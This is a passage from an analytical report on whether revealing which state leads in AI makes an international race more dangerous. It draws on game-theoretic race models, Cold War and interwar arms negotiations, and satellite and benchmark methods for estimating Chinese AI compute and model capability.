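*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), challenges the idea that a close race is always the most dangerous kind. In its model, both states always know how far apart they are. The model therefore cannot compare openness with secrecy, but it can show how states would respond to gaps of different sizes.

In each period, the two states can use a technology at once or wait until they understand it better. More powerful versions improve a state's chance of victory but also raise the risk of disaster. In one example, the laggard's best version carries an 11 per cent risk of disaster with each use. If the laggard caught up with the leader, it could achieve the same performance at a risk of 1 per cent.

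A laggard with a poor chance of winning, or with only moderate enmity towards the leader, waits. The race then becomes more dangerous if the laggard catches up, as in the other models. But a laggard that strongly fears defeat, and whose inferior technology might still win, will gamble on it immediately. The leader may then hurry too, to finish before the laggard causes a disaster. In this case, the race becomes safer if the laggard catches up. Stafford and colleagues show that, for a range of risks and speeds of progress, a gap is more dangerous than a tie when enmity multiplied by how well the laggard's technology performs is above a certain value.

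A test that reveals a wide gap is therefore reassuring only if the laggard has little chance of winning or little to fear from losing. A bitter rival that learns it is 12 months behind might accept defeat, while one that is 6 months behind might deploy a system it barely understands. Stafford and colleagues also consider a world in which spying makes secrets impossible to keep. Hostile rivals might be more careful if openness made them equally capable, but weak laggards could become strong enough to gamble, and a leader would be tempted to use a temporary advantage before it disappeared.

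They also find that safety knowledge can backfire. In an example with an enmity of 0.3, both states hold back as long as each use of their most powerful technology carries more than about a 20 per cent risk of disaster. If the risk is below about 17 per cent, both use it at every stage of the race. A safety technique that reduced the risk from 21 to 16 per cent could therefore make an eventual disaster more likely. A larger improvement would avoid this problem, because once states use the technology at every stage, reducing the risk further only makes disaster less likely.

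### When pausing is the selfish choice

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives two states a starker choice. Each can pause, which removes the risk of losing control of its AI, or race, which leaves a 15 per cent risk if it wins. A state that pauses can still win later, but racing against a paused rival improves a state's chances of winning. A safe victory is worth 1, and a disaster costs both states *C*. Unlike enmity in the earlier models, this cost has no upper limit, so a disaster can be far worse than losing to a rival.

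Depending on *C* and the capability gap, the states find themselves in one of four situations:

| Situation | What the states do |
|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause, whatever they expect from each other |
| Trust | Each pauses if it expects the other to, and races if it does not |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races |
| Preemption | Both race |

Roussel and colleagues also vary the uncertainty about the technology, *σ*. If the states are level and the winner takes everything, then when *σ* is 0.1, each state is willing to pause alongside the other once *C* exceeds about 1.6, and to pause alone once it exceeds about 8.9. When *σ* is 0.2, those thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, so both states choose to pause at much lower estimates of the danger. Reducing the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7 lowers the threshold for pausing together by about as much as doubling the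 uncertainty does.

Both states know the capability gap throughout, so this result does not support keeping the ranking secret. *σ* describes how unsure the states are that a lead will bring victory, and publishing test results would not necessarily change it. In the formula for winning, it plays the same role as luck in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, where a *σ* of 0.1 would be a decisiveness of 10 and a *σ* of 0.2 a decisiveness of 5.

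Roussel and colleagues leave uncertainty about the gap itself to future work but conjecture that it would also make a pause easier. An example based on their formulas supports this. Suppose *σ* is 0.1, the winner takes everything, a disaster has a payoff of −2, and one state has an 80 per cent chance of winning if both pause or both race. Winning by racing is then worth 0.85 − 0.15 × 2 = 0.55.

If neither state knows which of them is ahead, each has an expected payoff of 0.5 when both pause. Racing alone would raise a state's average chance of winning to 74 per cent, but its expected payoff would fall to 0.74 × 0.55 = 0.41. Each is therefore willing to pause if it trusts the other to do so.

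Without disclosure, a joint pause requires only trust. If a test reveals the ranking, the laggard expects only 0.2 from a joint pause. Racing while the leader pauses would give it a 53 per cent chance of winning, worth 0.29, so it races. The leader was willing to pause, but once the laggard races, the leader does better by racing too.

Both states do worse in the race than they would in a joint pause. The leader expects 0.38 instead of 0.8, and the laggard expects −0.13 instead of 0.2. Knowing the ranking has ended their voluntary restraint, but a bargaining range remains because both would gain from an enforceable treaty that made them pause.

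### Giving the laggard a reason to stay out

A leader might preserve that restraint by giving the laggard technology in return. Stafford and Trager model such a bargain in *The IAEA Solution* (2022), also a preliminary draft. The paper is named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps states use nuclear technology peacefully. The laggard stops its own research, and the leader hands over an older discovery each time it makes a new one. There are also fewer accidents, since only the leader is testing new technology. If either side breaks the arrangement, the race resumes.

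Paying the laggard to stop sometimes works less well than sharing technology with it. If the leader pays, the gap keeps growing until the laggard is no longer a threat, and the leader can then stop paying. The laggard foresees this and may never agree. Shared technology keeps the gap constant, so the laggard can always threaten to start again.

When ordinary advances in AI bring only modest benefits, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up, with or without a deal. When they bring larger benefits, the laggard keeps racing however far behind it is, and a deal may require a gap that is neither too small nor too large. In one example, a laggard that is one discovery behind would rather race, and a leader that is three or more ahead would rather not share, so they make a deal only when the gap is exactly two.

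Higher stakes can make a deal more likely. When Stafford and Trager reduce the penalty for losing from 4 to 1 in the same example, the laggard will accept a deal at any gap, but the leader no longer fears defeat enough to offer one. A leader might therefore be more willing to share technology after a test confirmed that its lead was moderate, but could lose interest if the test showed an overwhelming lead.

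### How far the models apply

Most of these models have only two players, which may exaggerate the importance of information. If Armstrong and colleagues' first race had five teams instead of two, the risk would be 60 per cent when no team knew any team's capability, including its own. It would be 67 per cent whether each team knew only its own capability or everyone's. With so many competitors, someone is usually willing to cut corners. Even if the United States and China are the only governments in the race, each has several competing companies.

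Another important assumption is that rivals choose their safety levels only once, whereas real governments can watch each other and respond. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study this possibility in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, after the heads of several leading American AI companies publicly supported slowing development so that safety work could catch up. Their players are two firms, but they think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Each firm can speed up or slow down at any time, and its progress is dangerous only when it runs ahead of safety research.

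In this model, firms can restrain themselves because each knows that if it speeds up, the other will follow. But if they can hide new systems until release, a firm that cheats can build a lead before its rival notices. At moderate levels of danger, restraint then lasts only if the delay before release is short enough. Transparency helps here by showing each firm what its rival is doing in time to respond. This is closer to monitoring compliance than to ranking their capabilities. Emery-Xu and colleagues likewise note that information may play a different role when agreements are possible, because states can make their restraint depend on their rival's behaviour.

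The first two models also oversimplify the trade between safety and speed by assuming that each unit of precaution reduces performance by one unit. Some real safety methods also make a system more useful, which would weaken the incentive to abandon them. On the other hand, those models initially assume that only the winner can cause a disaster. When Emery-Xu and colleagues allow the loser's carelessness to cause one too, both states invest less in safety, because some of the benefit goes to their rival.

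Enmity is even harder to estimate, because a government may have little idea how much its rival fears defeat. The models usually assume that both sides feel the same enmity and know it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* treats conquest by a rival as equally bad as a global catastrophe, but acknowledges that this is probably unrealistic. If defeat is less bad than a catastrophe, a state has less to fear from breaking a deal and then losing the race, so cheating could be more tempting when the risk of catastrophe is low. Lower enmity therefore does not always make a treaty more stable, even though it makes an unrestricted race safer.

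People may not behave as the models predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired volunteers, who chose between safe and unsafe development over at least five rounds. Each unsafe choice moved a player 1.5 steps forward instead of 1 and paid more, but raised that player's risk of a setback after winning or tying. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

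Players chose the unsafe option about as often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent as when it was 60 per cent. They were more likely to choose it if their opponent had just done so. They also seemed to take more risks when behind and fewer when ahead, though this effect was significant in only some of the analyses. Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned to test these patterns, and the risk fell on one player instead of both. Still, the results suggest that a state that is behind could take more risks when it learns that its rival is rushing, even if it knows that rushing is dangerous.

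### Does a more dangerous race make a deal likelier?

The information that makes a race dangerous can also make a deal more valuable. In Armstrong and colleagues' model with an enmity of 1, suppose the states learn that the gap is 0.2. The leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.2 and still win, so it expects a payoff of 0.2 from racing and the laggard expects 0. A joint project with full precautions would produce a total payoff of 1. The leader would accept any share above 0.2 and the laggard would accept any share, which leaves a bargaining range of 0.8.

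If the states learn that the gap is 1, the leader can win with complete safety and expects the full prize. The bargaining range for a treaty then disappears, unless the leader fears something other than an accident, such as war.

But the narrow gap that makes a deal so valuable also makes cheating tempting. If both states promised full precautions, the laggard could overtake the leader by secretly cutting its safety level to just under 0.8. It would then have almost an 80 per cent chance of winning safely, which is worth more than most shares the leader might offer. A deal between close rivals needs strong compliance monitoring, or a way to combine their projects so that neither can race ahead alone.

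Danger can help solve this problem too, because it makes cheating less attractive. In one case Fudenberg and Koh work through, safety research advances at half the maximum speed of AI development, and a firm's own progress raises its profits twice as fast as its rival's progress lowers them. If racing would bring disaster at an average rate below 0.5 per unit of time, permanent restraint cannot last. Between 0.5 and 1, both restraint and racing are stable, so the outcome depends heavily on what each firm expects of the other. An agreement could help here even without strong penalties, by leading both firms to expect restraint. Above 1, permanent racing is no longer stable.

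However, firms may not stop quickly even when the danger is high. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) finds that when the risk of disaster is high enough relative to profits, each firm wants to stop only if its rival does. If the firms cannot monitor each other perfectly, they enter a war of attrition, in which each keeps racing in the hope that the other will stop first.

Governments also have to believe in the danger and care about it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a race in which a state values only its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's. States in this race give no weight to disaster, so making the race more dangerous would not change their behaviour. Real governments are probably not so indifferent, but Rendall and colleagues think officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable. Roussel and colleagues are more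 hopeful. They cite opinion polls, open letters and new AI safety institutes as signs that fear of losing control has grown.

If that fear grew enough, a public ranking would do less harm. In the example based on Roussel and colleagues' formulas, the laggard learned it was behind and raced, because racing was worth 0.29 to it and pausing only 0.2. If new evidence persuaded both states that the loss from a disaster would be 4 instead of 2, racing alone would be worth 0.13 to the laggard, and both would pause even though they knew who was ahead.

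## What past arms negotiations show

Past arms negotiations offer a rough check on the mechanisms described so far. Negotiators' knowledge of a rival's weapons has ranged from an exact count to a guess that was wrong by a factor of fifty. To use these cases, we have to separate knowledge of a rival's strength from knowledge of its minimum terms, the least it would accept in a deal. Strong states can usually hold out for more, but a state's minimum terms also depend on its budget, its fears and its domestic politics. A government can therefore be right about a rival's strength and badly wrong about its terms.

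### A monopoly that everyone knew about

In 1946 everyone knew that the United States was ahead in nuclear weapons. It had dropped two atomic bombs on Japan the year before, and the Soviet Union had none. That June, Bernard Baruch, the American representative on a new United Nations commission, proposed that an international authority should control atomic energy. The United States would reduce its arsenal in stages, taking each step only after another part of the control system was in place. The Soviet Union wanted to abolish atomic weapons first and set up the authority afterwards. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the Soviet Union argued that negotiations could not be fair while the United States could use its monopoly to coerce other countries into accepting the plan.

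Both sides faced a commitment problem that no test of strength could have solved. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have accepted controls while the United States still had bombs, and nothing would have forced Washington to finish disarming. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have given up its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own.

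Neither government looked hard for a compromise. A history published by OSTI, the US Energy Department's office of scientific information, recounts that American officials disagreed about whether the Soviet Union should keep its UN veto, but considered no concessions on the authority or the stages. They saw the bomb as a counterweight to Soviet troops in Europe while American soldiers were going home. The commission approved the plan on 31 December 1946, with the Soviet Union abstaining, but the plan went no further.

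The United States and the Soviet Union both behaved much as sceptics of disclosure would predict. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), prominent American officials increasingly believed that their country could and should keep its nuclear monopoly. Stalin, who was close to having his own bomb, would not accept a plan that might preserve the American advantage even briefly.

But the two governments shared knowledge only of the gap at the time, not how long it would last. General Leslie Groves, who had led the American bomb project, was among those who thought the Soviet Union was far behind, but it tested a bomb in 1949. If American officials had known in 1946 that their monopoly would last only three more years, they would have had more reason to seek international control, but also more reason to consider a preventive war. The episode shows that a clear ranking is not enough to produce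 a deal, though a better forecast might have helped.

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, see more than enough causes for the failure. Mistrust had been growing since early 1945, the two countries' interests clashed around the world, and by mid-1946 the American administration had given up whatever hope it had. Zaidi and Dafoe also point out that influential Americans had seriously considered surrendering the monopoly. They wanted a deal despite their country's very large lead, but they lost the argument.

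### Ships that anyone could count

A quarter-century earlier, several naval powers had reached an agreement even though they all knew who was stronger. When the Washington Naval Conference opened in November 1921, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, astonished the delegates. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, he named existing ships for their countries to scrap and proposed a fixed ratio between their fleet sizes. For every 10 capital ships (the largest warships) that the United States and Britain each kept, Japan would keep 6.

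Such ships took years to build and were hard to hide, so the delegates had little to discover about each other's current strength. They disagreed about the ratio. Braisted explains in *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones* that American naval officers insisted on parity with Britain and a fleet at least one and two-thirds the size of Japan's. Japan's chief delegate, Admiral Kato, publicly asked for "slightly greater than 60 percent", and for near equality in purely defensive vessels. Hughes quoted this statement in a telegram published by the State Department's history office, *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*. He told the ambassador to do his utmost to persuade Tokyo not to insist on a change.

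Hughes also had help that Japan did not know about. Shortly before the conference, Herbert Yardley's "Black Chamber", a secret codebreaking bureau, had broken Japan's diplomatic code. It deciphered or translated nearly 5,000 of the delegations' messages over a few months, according to the U.S. Army's *Military Intelligence*, and learned the lowest ratio Tokyo would accept.

An example shows the value of such knowledge. Suppose an American negotiator values a treaty at 10 if Japan gets 60 per cent and at 6 if Japan gets 70 per cent, and values failure at 0. If he thinks Japan's minimum is equally likely to be 60 or 70, insisting on 60 brings him 5 on average, so he concedes 70 and gets 6. If he reads a cable showing that Japan will accept 60, he insists on 60 and gets 10. The countries sign a treaty either way, so the cable only makes the terms worse for Japan.

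The cable could also keep the talks from failing. If the negotiator had initially thought there was an 80 per cent chance that Japan would accept 60, he would have insisted on it, and the talks would have failed one time in five. A cable showing that Japan's minimum was 70 would have prevented that. Knowing a rival's minimum therefore has the same effect as knowing the leader's strength had in the earlier offer example.

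It is uncertain how much reading Japan's cables changed the result, because Tokyo might have settled for 60 per cent anyway. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* stresses that Japan could gain security at sea without paying for a new generation of capital ships. Its delegates said they wanted to escape "the burden of defense that stifles our industry". The treaty also limited fortified bases, which, according to *The Purposes of Arms Control*, was meant to favour defence over attack in the Pacific. A smaller fleet could protect Japan more easily if its rivals had no strong bases nearby.

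The different outcome in 1946 had more to do with the terms than with what each side knew. The naval treaty kept the ranking roughly as it was and saved everyone money, while Baruch's plan would eventually have ended the American advantage. An AI treaty could follow the naval model by fixing the ratio of two countries' computing power. But battleship ratios change slowly, whereas better training methods could make a chip ratio misleading within a year. The naval limits also needed enforcement. *The Purposes of Arms Control* notes that Germany and Japan both cheated on arms agreements between the wars.

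### A gap that did not exist

In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in the missile race, although the United States was in fact ahead. The Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, that October. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, then exaggerated his country's progress, saying in February 1959 that it had organised the mass production of ICBMs. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, Bird and Bird's CIA collection on the episode, describes how the agency's analysts accepted this claim as fact.

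In Fearon's theory, a boast that a weak state could make as easily as a strong one should not change a rational rival's mind. Khrushchev's boasts worked because tests had proved that the Soviet Union could build long-range missiles, while Soviet secrecy hid how few it had built. American estimates of the number depended heavily on who made them, and the highest came from the Air Force, which stood to gain most from a large Soviet threat. *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960*, a declassified intelligence memoir, describes press reports that the Soviet Union had hundreds of operational launchers and the United States had none.

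The table compares two later figures with forecasts that Bird and Bird reproduce. The first is a revised American estimate, which the State Department's history office published as *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*. The second is the number of deployed missiles that Day gives in *Of myths and missiles*.

| Source of the figure | Soviet ICBMs or launchers |
|---|---|
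| Air Force forecast in 1960 for mid-1961 | about 200 |
| Army and Navy forecast in 1960 for mid-1961 | about 50 |
| Air Force dissent from the revised estimate, September 1961 | about 50 |
| Revised estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 |
| Day's figure for the true number | 4 |

Historians do not fully agree on the last figure. *MAD, not Marx* (Craig and Radchenko, 2018) puts the Soviet force at about a dozen around the start of 1960. Either number is a small fraction of what the Air Force expected.

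The mistake accelerated the arms race, because Khrushchev's rivals armed themselves against strength he had invented to make himself look strong. Bird and Bird write that the Soviet successes of 1957 led the United States to begin or speed up funding for about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once. According to *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, the false gap also contributed to the stationing of 60 American missiles in Britain, 30 in Italy and 15 in Turkey.

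Khrushchev knew that the United States was far ahead. Craig and Radchenko argue that he found American talk of Soviet superiority so obviously false that he blamed it on hostile forces in American politics. He still hoped for a deal. In December 1959 he proposed cutting the Soviet armed forces by at least a million men, and in February 1960 he told colleagues that he would sincerely offer to destroy missiles if the other side did the same.

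Khrushchev had high hopes for a summit in Paris in May 1960. Two weeks before it opened, Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane. President Eisenhower refused to apologise, and the summit collapsed. The U-2 flights had supplied some of the best evidence that the supposed Soviet lead in missiles did not exist. Eisenhower had once suspended them for sixteen months, partly because other officials hoped to negotiate over arms. The effort to measure Soviet strength thus helped to end the summit, though we cannot know whether the talks would have produced an agreement.

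Satellites were harder to shoot down than U-2s, and in August 1960 the first fully successful mission of Corona, a secret American satellite programme, returned more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights combined. Analysts now had to show that missiles were absent from an enormous country, which took far more pictures than finding a few missiles would have. By September 1961 they thought they had good coverage of more than half of the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be. A Soviet colonel, Oleg Penkovskiy, had also told Western intelligence that Khrushchev was bluffing. The estimate of Soviet ICBM strength fell sharply, but the Soviet Union was weak only in its ability to strike the United States. The same photographs confirmed that it had 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, mostly aimed at Europe.

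### Announcing who was ahead

The Kennedy administration publicised its nuclear advantage. On 21 October 1961 the deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, told a meeting of business leaders that the United States had 600 heavy bombers and tens of thousands of nuclear delivery vehicles. In excerpts printed by Time, he said that even after a surprise attack the United States could strike back with at least as much force as the Soviet Union could use in a first strike.

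In *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric* (1986), Gilpatric said that the administration wanted the speech to convince the Soviet Union that the United States would meet any threat to Berlin, and to persuade European allies to accept a new military strategy. He found that his talks with allied defence ministers went more easily afterwards.

Khrushchev already knew who was ahead, but he learned from the speech that the Americans knew too, and the speech made the imbalance public. A year later the two countries came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

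A declassified CIA study, *The Soviet Missile Base Venture in Cuba* (1964), connects the two events. It argues that by autumn 1961 Soviet leaders could see that the Americans knew they were ahead and intended to publicise and increase their lead. By January 1962, according to a Soviet source whom the CIA considered reliable, Khrushchev had decided to do his best to correct the imbalance within a year.

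His missile programme at home was too slow for that. The study estimated that in spring 1962 the Soviet Union had fewer than 50 launchers able to reach the United States, against 110 to 125 American missiles on land and at sea. Forty launchers in Cuba would increase the Soviet missile threat to the American mainland by more than half within months. RussianSpaceWeb counts only about 20 newer ICBMs and six vulnerable launch pads for the older type by October 1962, so the true Soviet position was even weaker than the study estimated.

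On this reading, publicity pushed a weaker state into a dangerous shortcut. But the CIA's source also said that Khrushchev's biggest motive for changing the balance was frustration over Germany and Berlin. The study lists several other motives, including rivalry with China, and warns that two or more opinions are possible on almost every question about why the Soviets acted as they did.

Historians still disagree about why Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba. After Soviet records became available, several Russian historians concluded that he mainly wanted to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American attack. Craig and Radchenko emphasise prestige, arguing that Khrushchev resented that the United States could place missiles near his borders while denying him the same right. They found that he made this comparison in notes for a letter to Kennedy in April 1961, six months before Gilpatric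 spoke.

The idea therefore came before the announcement, but the decision came after it. The speech probably made a plan that Khrushchev already had reasons to like more attractive. He had been getting some of the benefits of strength he did not have, which fits the earlier conclusion that an accurate test most harms a state that its rivals overestimate. The episode does not show how he would have reacted to the same facts without the American warning and promise to build more weapons.

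### Three inspections or seven

Meanwhile, the same governments were trying to ban nuclear tests. Scientists from both sides agreed on a system for detecting tests at technical talks in 1958, according to the Hoover Institution. That same year, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing if the United States and Britain did too. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) reports that the pause took hold seven months later, after many hurried tests. It lasted almost three years.

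The two sides therefore kept to a limited arrangement even while American confusion about Soviet missiles was at its worst. The pause ended when the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, the same month that the Americans revised their estimate. The timing appears to be a coincidence, because Craig and Radchenko show that Khrushchev had made his decision by early July. They attribute it to his wish to recover prestige lost over Berlin.

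A permanent ban was harder to agree on because it required monitoring compliance. Daley explains that instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. Western governments wanted to send inspectors to investigate suspicious tremors, but the Soviet Union feared that the inspectors would be spies. The table lists the positions given in Time's chronology, a letter from Kennedy to Khrushchev, and an April 1963 newspaper report, *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban* (Papers Past).

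| Date | Inspections a year sought by the West | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|
| August 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | 12–20 | none |
| Late 1962 | 8–10 | 2–3 |
| February 1963 | 7 | 2–3 |
| April 1963 | reportedly 30 over seven years, or just over 4 a year | 2–3, with a hint that even this might be withdrawn |

The gap between the two sides narrowed from 17 inspections to fewer than three, but they still did not agree, partly because of a misunderstanding about minimum terms. Khrushchev had the impression that the American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had said the United States might accept between two and four inspections. Kennedy replied that Dean remembered mentioning only eight to ten. If Khrushchev sincerely believed his version, he would have thought that his offer of two or three met the American minimum, and that Washington had then raised its demand.

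Both governments knew by then that the United States had more missiles, but they could not work out from this how many inspections the other would accept. Daley points out that neither three nor seven came from a technical expert. Each number was a political judgement about how much doubt a government could tolerate. American officials disagreed among themselves, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. They were still arguing about the minimum number to accept, so there was no fixed minimum for a spy to steal or an ambassador to reveal.

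In July 1963 Khrushchev stopped pressing for a complete ban on nuclear tests and accepted one that exempted underground tests. ADST (2016), an archive of interviews with American diplomats, notes that the Western powers had long favoured this. The talks opened in Moscow on 15 July, and the three governments signed the treaty 21 days later. Exempting underground tests removed the need for inspectors, so the governments did not have to settle how many to allow.

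The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, judges that the Limited Test Ban Treaty helped the superpowers go on developing nuclear weapons by making underground tests routine. The treaty did little to change who was ahead, which may be one reason both sides could accept it. The CIA's study of the Cuban crisis suggests that Khrushchev may have expected the ban to slow American weapons development more than Soviet development. If each side thought it would gain more than the other, a reliable forecast of the treaty's effects could have led one of them not to sign.

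Fear may have mattered more than any of this. Weisiger's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* (2024) argues that the danger of nuclear conflict during the Cold War became clear only with the Cuban missile crisis. The crisis gave both governments strong evidence that they shared this danger, and it made the lack of an agreement look worse to the side that was ahead as well as the side that was behind.

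### When the Soviet Union caught up

The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) ran from 1969 to 1972. By then the United States had lost its lead in missile numbers. American intelligence had counted 10 to 25 Soviet ICBM launchers in September 1961. A later estimate published by the Office of the Historian gave 205 to 235 for mid-1964. An intelligence paper released through The Black Vault, a website that collects declassified documents, put the number at 1,527 on 1 October 1972, along with 516 launchers on submarines and 195 heavy bombers and tankers.

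The United States had stopped at fewer ICBMs than the Soviet Union. Gilpatric recalled that the Air Force first wanted several thousand Minutemen, its main ICBM, and that the administration settled on 1,000. But the United States had more heavy bombers and was fitting several warheads to a single missile, so neither country was clearly ahead overall.

The figures also show how much American intelligence had improved. In 1960 analysts could not agree whether the Soviet Union would soon have 50 missiles or 200, but by 1972 they were giving an exact figure for more than a thousand launchers. The two countries signed a treaty limiting missile defences and an interim agreement freezing the number of missile launchers. Each used its own satellites to check on the other and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites, so neither had to admit inspectors, which had been a major obstacle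 in the test ban talks.

Supporters of transparency can reasonably say that satellites made this possible. The same photographs showed each government how many launchers its rival had and whether that rival was keeping to the limit, so neither had to rely on the other's word.

The new balance could also explain the agreements. Daley observes that some arms control treaties rest partly on both sides accepting parity and their own vulnerability. Once each country could retaliate after any attack, more missiles brought it little extra security, so it lost little by giving them up. Zaidi and Dafoe write that the strategic value of nuclear weapons levels off once a state can reliably retaliate, but they see no obvious point at which more AI capability would stop being useful. If there is no such point, two countries that learned they were equal in AI might race harder, as they do in several of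 the models.

*The Purposes of Arms Control* offers another explanation for the treaty on missile defences. It argues that some American supporters of arms control wanted fewer weapons, some wanted a more stable balance, and some wanted an advantage over the Soviet Union. All three groups could support the treaty because they expected its benefits to come at different times. Hirshleifer's racehorse owners could likewise cooperate because they disagreed about who would win. A convincing forecast of the treaty's long-term results might have led some supporters to abandon it.

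### Why these cases are hard to interpret

The Soviet Union caught up with the United States in nuclear weapons during the same years in which satellites made both arsenals visible. It is therefore hard to tell whether parity alone persuaded the superpowers to sign SALT I in 1972 or whether satellites did. To separate the two causes, we would need cases in which rivals were equal but could not see each other's arsenals, or were unequal and knew it.

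| Episode | Relative strength | How well the rivals knew it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, 1921–22 | Japan well behind | Well | Treaty |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | American monopoly | Well for the present, badly for the future | No deal |
| Test pause, 1958–61 | United States ahead | Badly on the American side | Informal deal that later collapsed |
| Test ban, 1963 | United States ahead | Fairly well | Partial treaty |
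| SALT I, 1969–72 | Roughly equal | Well | Treaty and interim agreement |

The Washington Naval Treaty and the test ban are the most useful comparisons, because the stronger state signed even though everyone knew it was ahead. They are evidence against the claim that a leader always loses interest in compromise when the ranking is clear. However, neither treaty required the leader to give up its position. The only leader in the table that was asked to do so was the United States in 1946, and it would not compromise on the terms. The test pause suggests that rivals can sometimes keep a modest agreement without a good idea of each other's strength, though this one lasted less than three years.

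Five episodes are too few to support a statistical conclusion, and they are not independent. The missile gap, the Cuban crisis and the test ban involved the same two governments within six years. Zaidi and Dafoe treat the Baruch Plan as a single observation whose outcome one large shock could have changed. They therefore recommend studying how leaders responded to information along the way, instead of drawing lessons mainly from the result. By that standard, Hughes's use of the cables and the American reaction to Sputnik are stronger evidence than which talks succeeded and which failed.

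The evidence also comes disproportionately from the American side. *The Purposes of Arms Control* and Zaidi and Dafoe both say that historians have far less material on the Soviet Union than on the United States. Yet several of the most important questions concern what Soviet leaders believed, such as whether Khrushchev felt cornered by Gilpatric's speech. On these questions, the declassified documents record American officials' guesses.

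Failed negotiations leave fewer records than successful ones, which produce treaty texts, public debates and memoirs. CNA partly corrects for this by also studying failures, including one it classes as an immediate failure. But if a government never opened talks because it knew it was ahead, historians would have no negotiation to study. The historical record may therefore understate the harm that sceptics of disclosure fear.

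## What governments can learn about each other's AI

In 1961 American analysts corrected their estimate of Soviet strength by counting launchers in photographs. A government can count a rival's AI data centres in much the same way, but it learns less from the count, because a country with far fewer chips may have models only a few months behind. Rendall and colleagues write that AI "escapes easy counting" and that assessments of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. They expect different parties to reach different conclusions about the balance of power, so two governments could go to war, each expecting to win.

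### Chips and data centres

Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI data centres in China. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated its computing power for the research group Epoch AI. They bought satellite images, identified the cooling units, and calculated how much heat those units could remove and therefore how much power the computers could draw. They checked whether a building was running by looking for water vapour above the cooling towers and for the coloured smears that moving fans leave in an image. They then used estimates of Huawei's chip sales to infer which chips were probably inside.

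The data centre at Horinger was running an estimated 113,000 Huawei chips, which together match 81,000 of Nvidia's H100s, the chip analysts use as a common unit. That is about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The 90 per cent range for Horinger is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, but even the top of that range is only about 12 per cent of Colossus 2's capacity, and the bottom is about 3 per cent.

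Estimates of a data centre's computing capacity go out of date within months. The timeline in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the site at 19,000 H100-equivalents in March 2026, 41,000 in May and 81,000 in August. A government still using the March figure in August would have underestimated the site's capacity by a factor of about four. The size of the world's largest AI data centre has also doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI.

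National totals are much less certain than figures for a single site. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, found that published estimates of China's data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15. Their building-by-building count gives China more than 24 gigawatts and the United States 56. But gigawatts measure electricity, and many data centres do little AI work. One zone at Horinger has buildings almost identical to the others but far fewer cooling towers, so it probably holds no powerful AI chips. Comparing chip makers suggests a wider gap between the two countries, since Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia.

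Chinese companies can also rent computers abroad, which photographs of China would not show. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, put this rented capacity at about a million H100-equivalents in 2026, some 12 times Horinger's, and expected it to reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) put the United States' share of the world's AI supercomputing performance at about 75 per cent and China's at 15 per cent, but it also warns that a machine's location does not show who uses it. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington needs something like a customer-identification scheme to find out who the users are. Barnett adds that smuggled chips may leave no formal records, and that governments may keep other chips in military sites they would not open to inspectors.

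### Released models

Leading Chinese developers often publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone with enough chips, including a foreign government, can run and test the models. The US government tests them at its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In May, CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested until then, was about eight months behind the American frontier. The tests that DeepSeek itself had reported suggested a lag of two months. CAISI had chosen its tests before it saw any results, and one of them had never been published, so developers could not have trained their models on it.

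CAISI gives each model an ability score and each task a difficulty score, and the difference between them determines the model's odds of solving the task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 on this scale and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, which gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds of solving any given task. If DeepSeek's model would solve a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it 93 per cent of the time. But on an easy task that DeepSeek's model solves 98 per cent of the time, GPT-5.5's success rate would be less than two percentage points higher.

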